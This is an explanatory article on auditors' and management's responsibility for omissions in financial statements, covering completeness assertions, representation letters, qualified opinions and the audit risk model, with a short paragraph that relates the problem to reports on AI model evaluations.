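# Auditors' responsibility for what financial statements leave out, and what carries over to AI evaluations

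## What completeness means in an audit and who is responsible for it

A company's financial statements report what it owns, what it owes and what it earned over a period. In an audit, an independent accountant examines those statements and normally gives a written opinion on whether they present a fair picture under the accounting rules. Statements can mislead by including something false, such as a sale that never happened, or by leaving something out. Auditors use the term *completeness assertion* for management's claim that the statements include everything they should.

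Suppose a contractor repairs a company's factory roof in December. The company owes the contractor $600,000, but nobody enters the bill in the accounts before the year closes on December 31. The company's stated debts are then $600,000 too low, and because the repair cost is missing too, its profit is $600,000 too high (ignoring tax). Nothing in the books looks wrong, because bookkeepers enter each transaction twice, here as a cost and as a debt, and with both entries missing the totals still balance.

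The company's executives, whom auditors call *management*, prepare the financial statements. The auditor tests the statements and gives an opinion on them. Investors and lenders, who cannot read the company's files, rely on the statements and the opinion.

For US public companies, the auditor's duties come from standards that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. AS 1000, the general standard in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, makes management responsible for the financial statements and their preparation, and the auditor responsible for the opinion on them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, every clean audit report goes to the shareholders and the board of directors, and it must state that the financial statements are management's responsibility and that the auditor's responsibility is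 to express an opinion on them.

Outside the United States, many auditors follow the international standards published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). Under IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, an audit starts from the premise that management has accepted certain duties. Management must prepare the statements and run whatever internal controls it needs to keep them free of material misstatement. It must also give the auditor all the relevant information it is aware of, and free access to staff. Because management only has to share information it is aware of, it can fulfil this duty and still leave a debt out of the statements if, for example, the roofer's invoice is sitting unread in someone's inbox.

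An auditor who misses an omission cannot simply answer that nobody mentioned the missing item. The PCAOB's AS 1000 describes an obligation to protect investors that goes beyond the auditor's relationship with management, and management's word alone is never enough evidence that nothing was left out.

### The reporting framework

The *reporting framework*, the accounting rules for what a company must record or disclose, determines whether the $600,000 belongs in the statements. The two best-known frameworks are US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP) and the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, generally requires audited statements under one or the other, according to *Assessing Materiality* by Munter (2022), then its acting chief accountant.

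Public-sector auditors describe the same arrangement in more general terms. *Financial Audit Principles* (2020), from INTOSAI, the international organisation of state audit offices, names an auditor, a "responsible party" and the intended users, who in government are mainly the legislature. It also names *criteria*, the benchmarks against which the auditor measures the information. In a financial audit, these generally come from the reporting framework.

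A law or regulator usually prescribes the framework, and where none does, management chooses one. Either way, INTOSAI wants the auditor to judge whether the framework is acceptable before the audit begins, though it concedes that there is no generally recognised, objective basis for that judgement. Auditors therefore presume that a framework is acceptable if it comes from an authorised standard-setter that follows an open process and considers the views of a wide range of interested parties. This is a weaker foundation than the confident wording of an audit opinion might suggest, but it has the major practical advantage that neither the company nor its auditor wrote the rules.

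Frameworks also differ in whether following their specific rules is enough. IFAC distinguishes a *compliance framework*, which requires only that the rules be followed, from a *fair presentation framework*, which recognises that management may have to disclose more than any specific rule requires. Under a fair presentation framework, an auditor can treat a missing disclosure as a misstatement if they judge that the statements are unfair without it, even if the company has followed every specific rule. But this is an exception within a long and detailed body of rules, and auditors do not normally work out from first principles what investors ought to know.

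### Material misstatement

Auditors look only for *material misstatements*, which are errors or omissions large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who use the statements. Every version of the concept includes omissions. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes IFRS, treats information as material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring" it could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

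Many accountants have preferred a numerical threshold, usually 5%. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), SEC staff considered a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4%, and asked whether management and the auditor could leave the errors uncorrected simply because 4% is less than 5%. (If the company with the new roof really earned $15 million, its missing bill would overstate net income by the same 4%.) The staff said no. A percentage may serve as a first step, but relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law."

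The staff also listed circumstances that can make a small misstatement material. It might turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, raise management's bonuses or conceal an unlawful transaction. It might also affect whether the company complies with its loan covenants, the conditions that a lender attaches to a loan. An unrecorded debt is especially likely to do that, since lenders often cap what a borrower may owe. Leaving out a $600,000 debt could therefore be material, even if the amount would otherwise be trivial, when recording it would put the company in default on a bank loan.

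This leaves room for judgement, and some of the people judging have an interest in the outcome. If an error is material to statements that a company has already issued, the company must correct and reissue them, which may cost executives part of their pay. For lesser errors, it can revise the old figures in its next set of statements. Munter reported that these revisions rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. He acknowledged that the rise might reflect better controls and audits, as some observers believe, but said his staff had seen analyses that appeared biased towards finding errors immaterial.

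The SEC staff want companies and auditors to consider misstatements together as well as individually, but they can't add up omissions they haven't found. Auditors therefore leave a margin. In the version INTOSAI describes, the auditor sets an overall materiality level for the statements and then tests to a lower one, so that undetected and uncorrected errors together are unlikely to exceed the overall level.

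### Reasonable assurance

An audit opinion must rest on *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the statements are free of material misstatement. The auditor gathers enough good evidence to reduce the risk of giving a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level. IFAC explains that this level falls short of certainty because an audit has inherent limits and most of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Time and money are also limited, and an opinion delayed for years while someone checked every document would be no use to an investor.

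Financial statements can therefore receive a clean opinion even if they leave out a material debt. INTOSAI states that reasonable assurance does not guarantee that an audit will detect every material misstatement.

### The five assertions

When management presents financial statements as fair, it makes several claims, most of them unstated. Auditors call these claims *assertions* and test them separately. Paragraph .11 of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, sorts them into five categories. The examples below come from an older version of the list, in the PCAOB's *AU Section 326 Evidential Matter* (1980).

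| Assertion | What management claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The assets and liabilities exist at the reporting date, and the recorded transactions took place during the period | The finished goods on the balance sheet are available for sale |
| Completeness | Everything that should be in the statements is in them | The notes payable on the balance sheet include all such debts |
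| Valuation or allocation | The amounts are appropriate | Customers' unpaid bills appear at the amount the company can realistically collect |
| Rights and obligations | The company holds or controls the rights to its assets, and the liabilities are its own | The amount shown for a lease reflects the company's rights to the property |
| Presentation and disclosure | The company has classified, described and disclosed each component properly | Debts under the heading "long-term" do not fall due within a year |

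The standard words the completeness assertion as a claim that the statements include every transaction and account that "should be presented" in them.

That wording is older than the PCAOB. The five categories entered US standards in August 1980 with Statement on Auditing Standards No. 31 (SAS 31), issued by the profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024), the PCAOB adopted the AICPA's standards in April 2003 on an "interim" basis. It later replaced SAS 31 with *Auditing Standard No. 15*, now AS 1105, and kept the five categories. The latest amendments, which apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), add requirements on electronic information and leave the 1980 completeness wording unchanged.

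The PCAOB lets auditors use a different set of assertions if it works equally well for identifying what could go wrong, and the international standards divide assertions into finer categories.

### What "should" does

The completeness assertion is the claim that financial statements include everything they should. To test whether a recorded sale occurred, an auditor looks for facts, such as a delivery, a customer or a payment. To test completeness, the auditor also needs a rule for what should be included, because countless facts about a company are absent from its accounts. The reporting framework supplies that rule by defining the full set of items the statements must match to be complete. The international standard, ISA 315 (Revised 2019), is likewise worded in terms of what "should have been recorded", in the version that ACCA, a professional body for accountants, sets out for its students.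 The claim there is that all such transactions and events have been recorded.

In a variation of the roof example, the company has only signed a contract by December, and the roofer will start work in April. The company expects to pay $600,000, and an investor might want to know that. But accounting rules do not generally treat a contract that neither side has begun to perform as a debt, so the balance sheet can be complete without the $600,000. Auditors use "complete" to mean complete according to the framework, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning.

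### Why completeness is different

The AICPA explained what sets completeness apart in an interpretation of April 1986, which the PCAOB inherited and later deleted, effective for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2010. In gathering evidence on the other four assertions, the auditor considers transactions and accounts that are in the statements. For completeness, the auditor considers whether any "have been improperly excluded". (The word "improperly" depends on the framework just as "should" does.)

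Auditors test existence and completeness in opposite directions, according to SAS 31 as reproduced by the PCAOB. To test existence, the auditor picks an item from the accounts and looks for evidence that supports it. To test completeness, the auditor starts with evidence that an item should be in the accounts and checks whether it is there. Finding a genuine invoice for every debt on the company's books would not reveal the roofer's missing bill, but an auditor who started with the newly repaired roof, or with a large payment to a contractor in January, might find it quickly.

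If a company records an asset at $600,000, it can have overstated that asset by at most $600,000. A missing debt has no recorded amount, so the accounts don't limit how large the error could be.

The four-to-one split is a little too neat. If the company had mistakenly recorded the roofer's bill at $60,000, an auditor would classify the error under valuation, even though most of the debt would still be missing. Missing footnotes are also hard to classify. The US completeness wording covers "transactions and accounts", which puts a missing disclosure closer to the fifth assertion, while ACCA's account of ISA 315 puts it under completeness. In all these cases, the practical difference is that an auditor can pull and question an entry that is too low, but has no entry to examine when the item is missing entirely.

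### Who answers for a missing item

The financial reporting framework determines what the statements must include, management asserts that they are complete, and the auditor designs tests of that assertion. If the company's bookkeeper lost a roofer's invoice, or an executive hid it, the statements are wrong and management is responsible. IFAC says explicitly that an audit does not relieve management of its responsibilities.

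The auditor has a narrower responsibility, which is to do an audit good enough to support reasonable assurance. Under the PCAOB's standards, the auditor chooses the nature, timing and extent of the tests to suit the risks rather than following a fixed list, so an auditor can work competently and still miss the bill. A careless auditor may also happen to audit a company whose statements leave nothing out. If the rules never required the item, neither management nor the auditor has necessarily failed, and an investor who feels misled may have to complain to the people who write the rules.

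AI developers publish results from tests of their own models. An outside party who attests to those results faces the same question as a financial auditor about what is missing. The developer may not have reported every relevant evaluation it ran, and those evaluations may not have addressed every risk that matters. No agreed framework lists the risks a developer must test and report, so it is unclear who decides what the results should include.

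## Management's written confirmation and what happens when it cannot be tested

Near the end of an audit, the company's executives sign a *representation letter* to the auditor. In it, they confirm several of management's assertions, including the completeness assertion that the company has recorded all its transactions.

The US rules for the letter are in AS 2805, one of the PCAOB's current standards. It is the successor to the PCAOB's *AU Section 333*, which took effect in 1998, and much of the old wording survives. Auditors elsewhere generally follow ISA 580, which the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009) reproduces with some local additions. (The FRC, or Financial Reporting Council, regulates auditors in the UK and has since replaced that edition.)

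The chief executive and the chief financial officer normally sign the letter. The auditor has to believe that they are responsible for the matters in it and know about them, directly or through others in the company. The auditor may also want a signature from someone closer to the records, such as the person who keeps the board's minutes. The FRC thought it appropriate for the board, instead of the executives, to give representations that are critical to the audit evidence.

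Under AS 2805, management makes the representations in the letter as of the date of the auditor's report, because events up to that day can change what the financial statements should include. If the audit of the company with the new roof ends in March, a letter from January would not cover an invoice that turned up in February. The letter also covers every year in the auditor's report, including years before the current executives arrived. Under both standards, the auditor must ask a new chief financial officer to sign even if she reasonably objects that she can't vouch for her predecessor's accounts, since she is now responsible for the statements as a whole.

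### What management confirms

Paragraph 11 of ISA 580 covers completeness. It requires the auditor to ask management to confirm that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access they agreed on, and that all transactions "have been recorded and are reflected in the financial statements." These claims differ, since a company could record every transaction and still withhold the board's minutes from the auditor.

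The PCAOB's list is longer and more specific. The table shows the items most relevant to omissions, and whether management and the auditor may agree to ignore immaterial matters.

| What management confirms | Can a materiality threshold apply? |
|---|---|
| The auditor has had access to all financial records, including the names of related parties and all dealings with them | No |
| The auditor has had access to complete minutes of the meetings of shareholders, directors and board committees | No |
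| Management has told the auditor about any communications from regulators on failings in financial reporting | No |
| There are no unrecorded transactions | Yes |
| There are no side agreements that the auditor doesn't know about | Not on the list of exemptions, but the model letter sets no threshold |
| There are no undisclosed claims that the company's lawyer considers likely and that the rules require it to disclose | Yes, if the threshold is one both sides understand |

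*Related parties* are people and businesses with close ties to the company, such as a director's family firm. Minutes are useful because a board often approves a loan or a large repair months before any invoice exists. A *side agreement* is a separate arrangement, written or oral, that changes what a recorded contract means. For example, the company might have recorded the roofer's $600,000 bill while an executive privately promised him another $200,000. The PCAOB added side agreements to the letter for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2014.

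The last row covers *unasserted claims*, which are claims that someone could bring but hasn't. Suppose a falling tile injured a passer-by during the repair. She has not sued, but the company's lawyer thinks she probably will. If the accounting rules require the company to disclose the claim, management has to confirm that the company has done so. (Auditors also write to the lawyer.) The item is limited by what the lawyer has advised and what the rules require. The letter's statement about possible violations of law is also limited, because management only has to consider matters that have come to its attention. The PCAOB's *AI 21*, an interpretation of AS 2805, explains that the auditor is not asking for "speculation on all possibilities of legal challenges".

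### Why some statements have no materiality threshold

Management and the auditor can agree on what counts as material for the letter, and may write a figure into it. In the PCAOB's model letter, management confirms that no *material* transactions are missing from the accounting records. If they agree on $100,000, an executive who knows about an unrecorded $40,000 bill can still sign honestly, unless something else about the bill makes it material. ISA 580's wording refers to all transactions, but the standard also lets the auditor give management a threshold.

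The PCAOB does not allow a materiality threshold for statements that are not directly related to amounts in the accounts, such as those about access to records and minutes. Two people can agree that a debt is too small to matter because they know its amount, but an auditor cannot tell whether missing minutes matter without reading them. They may record only routine business, or they may show that the directors guaranteed another company's $50 million loan. If management could hold back minutes it considered immaterial, it would be judging the importance of evidence that the auditor had never seen, when investors rely on the auditor to make that judgement.

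The letter's materiality limit also does not apply to fraud by management or by employees with important roles in the company's controls, because fraud by these people can affect other parts of the audit. A chief financial officer who falsifies $5,000 of expenses has barely changed the accounts, but the auditor has been relying on her word for much larger amounts.

### What the letter achieves

An executive who has to sign a statement has a reason to check it first. The FRC's edition says only that asking for a written answer instead of an oral one "may prompt management to consider such matters more rigorously". The chief financial officer might ask the factory manager whether any contractors are still waiting for payment, or ask the company's lawyers about possible claims. The auditor can ask for the letter to confirm that the officer made whatever inquiries she thought appropriate. However,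 the FRC did not expect this to require any formal process beyond what the company already had, so executives can sign the same words after doing very different amounts of work.

Management can also record exceptions in the letter. An executive who knows about a problem is supposed to change the relevant sentence, for example by confirming that there are no allegations of fraud except the one that the board discussed on December 7. The auditor can use a change like this, or a reluctance to sign a particular sentence, to decide where to look.

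Some of what an auditor needs to know can only come from management. The auditor can check each file the company hands over, but cannot tell from those files whether the company handed over everything. The FRC therefore treats management's written confirmation as necessary, however much other evidence the auditor has.

Finally, executives acknowledge in the letter that fair presentation is their job. If the roofer's bill comes to light a year later, they can't easily say that they had left it to the auditor to find, or that nobody had asked them about it.

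Management gives most of these confirmations "to the best of our knowledge and belief". The phrase appears in the PCAOB's model letter, and the FRC allows it as long as the auditor has found no evidence that the statements are wrong. The qualification seems fair, since nobody can swear to the absence of something they have never heard of. But it turns the completeness assertion from a claim about the accounts into a claim about what two or three executives know.

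### Liability for misleading the auditor

Executives of US public companies can face legal action for what they tell the auditor. The SEC's Rule 13b2-2 (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025) bars directors and officers from making a materially false or misleading statement to an accountant in connection with a required audit. It also bars them from omitting a material fact if the omission makes their other statements misleading. An executive who confirms that the auditor has seen all the minutes, knowing that she has withheld one set, could face legal action on either ground.

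That part of the rule dates from 1979. After Congress asked for more in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) added a ban on actions to "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" an auditor. Even if the action fails, the ban applies to anyone who knew, or should have known, that it could make the financial statements materially misleading if it succeeded.

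During the consultation, several commenters wanted the SEC to require an intent to deceive. The SEC refused, explaining that "fraudulently" applies only to "influence" and that it had long brought cases over misleading information that people had supplied negligently. It added that it did not intend to punish "honest and reasonable mistakes". So "I didn't know" is a weaker defence than the wording of the letter might suggest. A chief financial officer who signs without asking anyone about unpaid bills may believe what she signed, but the SEC could argue that she should have asked.

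The ban also covers people outside the company who act under an officer's direction. The SEC's examples include customers, suppliers and lenders who send the auditor false confirmations or make side agreements that help mislead the auditor. The roofer could therefore be liable if an executive persuaded him to tell the auditor in writing that the company owed him nothing.

This should give investors only limited comfort. The 2003 ban covers financial statements that companies must file with the SEC, so it does little for the audit of a small charity or a family firm. Executives who are already hiding a large debt have also accepted the risk of prosecution, so they may be willing to sign another false document.

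### Why a signature is not enough

Suppose the roofer emailed his invoice to a factory manager who has since left, and nobody else has seen it. The chief financial officer signs the letter in good faith. The auditor also examines the company's controls and correctly finds that clerks enter every invoice that reaches the accounts department, but the roofer's invoice never got there. The chief financial officer and the clerks missed the invoice for the same reason, so the letter and the controls finding support each other, but neither helps the auditor find the missing invoice.

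In its 1986 interpretation, which the PCAOB reproduces, the AICPA concluded that management's written representations are not sufficient evidence of completeness, either on their own or combined with the auditor's assessment of *control risk*. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will fail to prevent or catch a misstatement.

Under the interpretation, the auditor should first consider the *inherent risk* of omission, meaning the likelihood, before considering any controls, that items are missing. If the missing items could be material when added to errors elsewhere in the accounts, the auditor should perform substantive procedures, which are tests aimed directly at finding misstatements. Procedures for detecting omissions include comparing the figures with what the auditor would expect and testing related records in which an omitted item might show up. Good controls can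 reduce the amount of testing but can't eliminate it.

That interpretation is no longer in force, but a letter from management is still not enough. Under AS 2805, representations are part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for the procedures that an opinion needs. ISA 580 goes slightly further, in that even reliable representations do not reduce the amount of other evidence the auditor needs.

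Other evidence can also undermine the letter. If the auditor finds that the company paid a roofer $600,000 in January for a repair done in December, management's statement that nothing is unrecorded looks wrong. The auditor must investigate and consider whether to trust management's other representations. Even if the mistake was honest, the executive who made it may be wrong about other things she stated with the same confidence.

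Management's word is stronger evidence when it concerns management's own plans, because executives know what they intend. If a company intends to close a division, the auditor may find little independent evidence of that intention, so under AS 2805 the auditor obtains a written representation to help fill the gap. Management's word is much weaker evidence that a volunteer outside a supermarket put every coin in the charity's bank account.

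### When no other evidence exists: cash donations

Cash donations to charities are the standard example of income whose completeness an auditor can't test. Suppose passers-by put $100 into a collecting tin, and the volunteer removes $20 before handing it in. The charity's staff count, record and deposit $80, so the cash count, ledger and bank statement all agree, and no document shows that $100 was given.

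An unrecorded donation is harder to find than an unrecorded supplier's bill. The supplier will eventually ask for payment, but a donor has already given the money and expects nothing back, so nobody outside the charity has a reason to complain. Forecasts don't help much either. The accounting network RSM points out that fundraising income is often very hard to predict, whereas a business usually has invoices and a steadier pattern of sales. It adds that many charities rely on volunteers and have too few staff to divide up financial duties, which makes their records less reliable.

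Canadian auditors have a standard paragraph for this problem. *Modified Audit Opinions*, published by CPABC, British Columbia's professional body for accountants, gives sample wording in which the auditor explains that the organisation receives fundraising revenue "the completeness of which is not susceptible to satisfactory audit verification". The auditor therefore checked only the amounts in the organisation's records, and could not determine whether revenue, the surplus for the year, cash flows, current assets or net assets needed adjustment.

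Real audit reports use almost the same words. The auditor of the Wellspring Chinguacousy Foundation (2026), a Canadian charity, applied them to donations in the year to March 31, 2025, and the auditor of Wellspring (2026) applied them to fundraising in the year to March 31, 2026. The auditor of Myeloma Canada (2025) applied them to "donations and cash receipts" in the 2024 accounts. All three auditors gave *qualified opinions*, meaning they accepted the statements except for a particular matter.

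These paragraphs are honest, but a donor learns very little from them. The auditor doesn't accuse anyone of theft or estimate how much might be missing. The wording would be the same for a charity that lost nothing and for one that lost a third of its collections. It also tends to recur every year. CPABC explains that when a problem from the previous year remains unresolved, the auditor has to qualify the figures for both years, and its sample is written for that situation.

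Still, cash donations need not lead to a qualified opinion. AUASB, Australia's audit standard-setter, warns auditors not to qualify charities' accounts routinely. They should consider whether the cash is material and whether the charity's controls reduce the risk. A charity that receives 98% of its income by bank transfer may not need a qualification for the cash from a few collection tins. Penny Appeal Canada's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2026) gives a clean opinion for the year to December 31, 2025, under the same Canadian accounting standards for non-profits as the two Wellspring reports.

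The 1986 interpretation mentions casinos and some charities as cases where the auditor may find it difficult to reduce the risk to an acceptable level without relying on controls. If two people seal each numbered tin before it goes out, and two others open and count it when it returns, the volunteer in the example can't easily remove $20. But the charity has to do this at the time, because an auditor who arrives the following spring can't recreate a missing count. AUASB's guidance identifies the gap as the period after the charity should have gained control of the money but before its records begin.

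### Qualified opinion, disclaimer or withdrawal

The donation problem is a *scope limitation*, an obstacle that stops the auditor from obtaining the evidence needed for an opinion. Under AS 2805, if the auditor can't perform a necessary procedure on a material matter, the limitation remains even if management has confirmed the matter in a signed letter.

The auditor then has two main choices under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*. In a qualified opinion, the auditor says the statements are fair "except for" the possible effects of the problem. In a *disclaimer of opinion*, the auditor declines to give any opinion. The choice depends on how much the missing evidence could matter, and a gap that could affect many figures is usually more serious than one that affects a few. ISA 705, the international standard on these modified reports, uses the word *pervasive* for this idea. The auditor qualifies the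 opinion if the possible effects are material but confined to one area, such as donations, and disclaims if they could be both material and pervasive.

The PCAOB requires the auditor to use "except" or "exception" in a qualified opinion, because phrases such as "subject to" are not clear or forceful enough. The exception must also refer to the possible effects on the accounts, not to the limitation itself. "Except for the limitation on our work" would describe the auditor's difficulty, but readers need to know that the revenue figure might be wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor should not list the procedures performed, since a long list might make readers forget that there is no opinion.

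If the auditor *knows* that something is missing, the auditor has to report that the statements break the accounting rules, not issue a scope qualification or a disclaimer. Suppose the auditor has found the roofer's invoice and management refuses to record it. The auditor has the evidence, so the report must contain either a qualified opinion that explains the error and, where practicable, gives its effects, or an *adverse opinion*, in which the auditor concludes that the statements as a whole are not fair. The PCAOB does not let an auditor disclaim to avoid reporting this.

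The consequences of a modified opinion depend on who reads it. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies warns that New York State will not accept charities' annual filings if the accounts deviate from US GAAP, and gives a qualified opinion as an example. It is unclear whether the warning covers a qualification over untestable donations, which reflects missing evidence rather than a known breach of GAAP. Some US government bodies have kept operating without any opinion. Auditors have disclaimed an opinion on the accounts of AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, for nine years, according to its inspector general's *Audit of AmeriCorps' FY2025 Consolidated Financial Statements*. They also reported 11 material weaknesses, or serious failings in its controls. KPMG disclaimed an opinion on the September 2025 balance sheet of the Small Business Administration, which supports lending to small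 firms, according to its inspector general's *Report 26-03*. A disclaimer warns readers that they can't rely on an audit, but it doesn't fix the records, and an organisation that doesn't need investors may be able to operate with one for a long time.

### When management is the obstacle

The PCAOB treats missing audit evidence differently depending on whether circumstances or the client caused the gap. If a fire destroys the company's payment records, the auditor weighs the importance of the gap and chooses between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer of opinion. If an executive refuses to hand over the same records and the gap is significant, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

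There are good reasons to respond more harshly to the executive's refusal than to the fire. The executive may well know what is in the records and prefer that the auditor doesn't, whereas the fire is no evidence of what they contained. A mild response would also be easy to exploit. If refusing access led only to an "except for" paragraph, a company with a large hidden debt could close off that part of its records and accept the qualification as the less damaging outcome.

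Under ISA 705, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction on the audit and, if management refuses, takes the matter to the board. If the possible effects on the accounts are both material and pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practical and legal. Otherwise, the auditor should disclaim an opinion. Resigning keeps the auditor from being associated with the accounts, but it may leave investors with less information than a disclaimer, which at least gives the reasons.

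Management's refusal to sign the representation letter is a scope limitation. Under AS 2805, it rules out a clean opinion and is ordinarily enough for the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw. A qualified opinion may still be appropriate, depending on what management won't confirm and why. In another interpretation, the PCAOB discusses this rule alongside the one on access to records, which has no materiality limit. Management therefore can't expect a clean opinion if it withholds a file on the grounds that it is trivial.

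Under ISA 580, the auditor must disclaim an opinion if management will not confirm in writing that it has given the auditor all relevant information, that all transactions have been recorded, and that it is responsible for preparing the accounts. The auditor must also disclaim if they doubt management's integrity so seriously that these confirmations are not reliable, even when signed. If management refuses any other representation, the auditor discusses the refusal with management, reconsiders management's integrity and then decides how the refusal affects the opinion.

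A missing letter from management can stop an audit, even though a signed one proves little. An honest executive has little reason to refuse to sign, particularly when the letter says "to the best of our knowledge and belief" and she can write in any exceptions she knows about. If she still won't sign, the auditor has to wonder what she knows. A signature is much less informative, because a careless or dishonest executive might sign too.

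## How auditors decide where omissions are likely

A company with 5,000 suppliers could owe any of them money that isn't in its accounts, and the auditor has time to check only some of them. Management may know where the records are weakest, but the auditor chooses the tests. If management chose them, a chief financial officer who was hiding a bill could steer the auditor towards suppliers whose accounts were in order. An honest one would probably pick the records she knew best, which wouldn't include a roofer's invoice that nobody had recorded. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company's staff can't predict them.

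The auditor decides what to test by assessing risk. The international rules for this are in ISA 315 (Revised 2019), and the US rules are in the PCAOB's AS 2110. Singapore has adopted the international standard as *Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2021), issued by its institute of chartered accountants (ISCA). The international and US rules follow much the same sequence. The auditor learns how the business works, asks what could be wrong in its accounts, rates each risk, examines the company's controls and decides which accounts and assertions need testing.

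*Trade payables*, the amounts a company owes its suppliers, illustrate these steps. Companies seldom invent debts to suppliers, so auditors usually worry that some are missing.

### Learning how the business works

Under ISA 315, the auditor must question management and other staff, compare figures to see whether they make sense together, and observe and inspect things. Questioning other staff is important for finding omissions because the finance department may never have heard of the roof repair, but anyone who works in the factory would remember it. ISCA also suggests asking the company's lawyers about lawsuits and warranties, and its sales staff about arrangements with customers.

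The auditor also has to understand the steps a transaction goes through, from its start to the financial statements. At a typical manufacturer, an employee orders steel, the warehouse signs for it, the supplier sends an invoice, and a clerk enters the invoice in the ledger. If the invoice is lost, the warehouse still has a record that the steel arrived. But the warehouse doesn't sign for services such as a roof repair, so if the factory manager hired the roofer by phone, the invoice may be the only document the company has.

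Comparing figures can suggest that something is missing without showing what. Suppose the company buys $7.3 million of goods and services a year, or $20,000 a day, and normally pays after 45 days. It should owe its suppliers about $900,000 at any time. If the books show only $600,000, the company may have started paying faster, or $300,000 of bills may be missing.

The auditor must not plan this work in a way that favours evidence supporting management's claims or excludes evidence against them. However, ISCA does not expect auditors to search for every possible source of evidence, so an auditor can follow the rules and still not speak to the one person who knew about the roof.

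### Asking what could be missing

AS 2110 suggests that auditors look for likely sources of misstatement by asking "what could go wrong?" For trade payables, the answers might include a supplier who delivered in December but didn't send the bill until February, a manager who put a disputed invoice in a drawer, or a clerk who entered a December bill in January's records. The clerk's error would make the old year's figures too low and the new year's too high.

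Some risks affect the financial statements as a whole. If half of the accounts department resigned in November, almost any figure could be wrong. Other risks concern a particular assertion, such as the completeness of payables. For example, repair bills from the factory might never reach the ledger. The auditor can design a test for a risk that specific, but is likely to respond to a general risk more broadly, such as by putting more experienced people on the audit.

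Larger companies often have their own process for identifying risks to their financial reporting, and the auditor has to understand it. Under ISA 315, an auditor who finds a risk that management missed must consider whether the company's process should have caught it and, if so, find out why it didn't. The same cause may have led to other omissions, so a company that overlooked its repair bills may also have overlooked its legal bills.

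### Rating the inherent risk

The auditor then rates the inherent risk, before considering controls, by judging how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. ISCA describes a "spectrum" of inherent risk and lists five factors that can raise it. The examples here apply these factors to the company with the new roof.

| Factor | What could make missing payables more likely |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Forty sites order their own repairs, and each handles invoices differently |
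| Subjectivity | The roofer has not sent a bill, so someone has to estimate it |
| Change | The company switched to new accounting software in November |
| Uncertainty | The company disputes the quality of the work and may not have to pay in full |
| Susceptibility to bias or fraud | Recording the bill would break a condition of the company's bank loan |

A risk near the top of the spectrum is a *significant risk*, and the auditor has to respond to it with more demanding work.

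The PCAOB's standard AS 2110 lists factors for deciding which accounts matter, starting with their size and composition. Size is a poor guide to omissions because every missing bill lowers the recorded payables balance. A company that recorded none of its debts to suppliers would show a balance of zero. The list also includes the volume and complexity of transactions, changes since the previous year and the possibility of significant contingent liabilities, all of which can point to a missing debt even when the recorded balance is small.

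### Assessing the controls

The auditor next considers whether the company's own controls would catch the omission. For the controls that matter most to the audit, ISA 315 requires the auditor to evaluate their design and check that the company has put them in place. Asking staff is not enough for that check.

Many controls over payables cover only invoices that reach the accounts department, so they can't catch the roofer's. A monthly list of deliveries without invoices would reveal a missing bill for steel, but not the one for the roof. To catch that, the company could forbid contractors to start work without a numbered purchase order and have someone follow up every order that has no invoice. Even this fails if the factory manager ignores the rule.

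Under ISA 330, *The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks*, an auditor who takes a company's controls into account when rating risk must test that those controls work. An auditor who doesn't plan to test them must treat the overall risk as equal to the inherent risk, as if the company had no controls. The auditor must also test controls when direct tests of the figures can't provide enough evidence, as might happen at a company whose software orders and pays for goods automatically, leaving no records outside the system.

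### Choosing the accounts and assertions

An assertion is *relevant* if the auditor has identified a risk of material misstatement in it, and an account with at least one relevant assertion is *significant*. For trade payables, completeness is usually relevant. Existence may not be, if the auditor sees no reason for the company to record debts it doesn't owe.

The auditor selects the accounts where omissions are likely based on inherent risk alone, which is the risk before considering the company's controls. Excellent controls over invoices are therefore not a reason to leave payables off the list, though they may reduce the testing that follows.

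The auditor must write down the risks and the reasons for the main judgements, and revise them if new information contradicts them. For example, an auditor who rated the risk of missing repair bills as low in October must change that rating after finding in February that the company has paid $600,000 to an unfamiliar contractor.

### The audit risk model

Auditors learn to connect these ratings with a simple formula:

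**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

*Audit risk* here is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor misses it. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests miss a material misstatement that exists. The auditor can lower detection risk by doing more or better tests, but can only estimate inherent risk and control risk because they depend on the company.

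Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5% for missing payables, and puts the inherent risk at 100% and the control risk at 50%:

5% = 100% × 50% × 10%

The detection risk can therefore be at most 10%. If 100 companies were in the same position, all of them would have material debts missing from their accounts without controls. Controls would fix the problem at 50 of them, and the auditor's tests would find it at 45 of the other 50. The remaining five would have misleading accounts and a clean opinion.

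Auditors calculate the detection risk they can accept by dividing their target audit risk by the product of inherent risk and control risk. With a target of 5%, the result varies widely depending on those two risks.

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 100% |

In the last row, the risk is down to 5% before the auditor tests any figures directly. Taken literally, the formula lets the auditor skip those tests.

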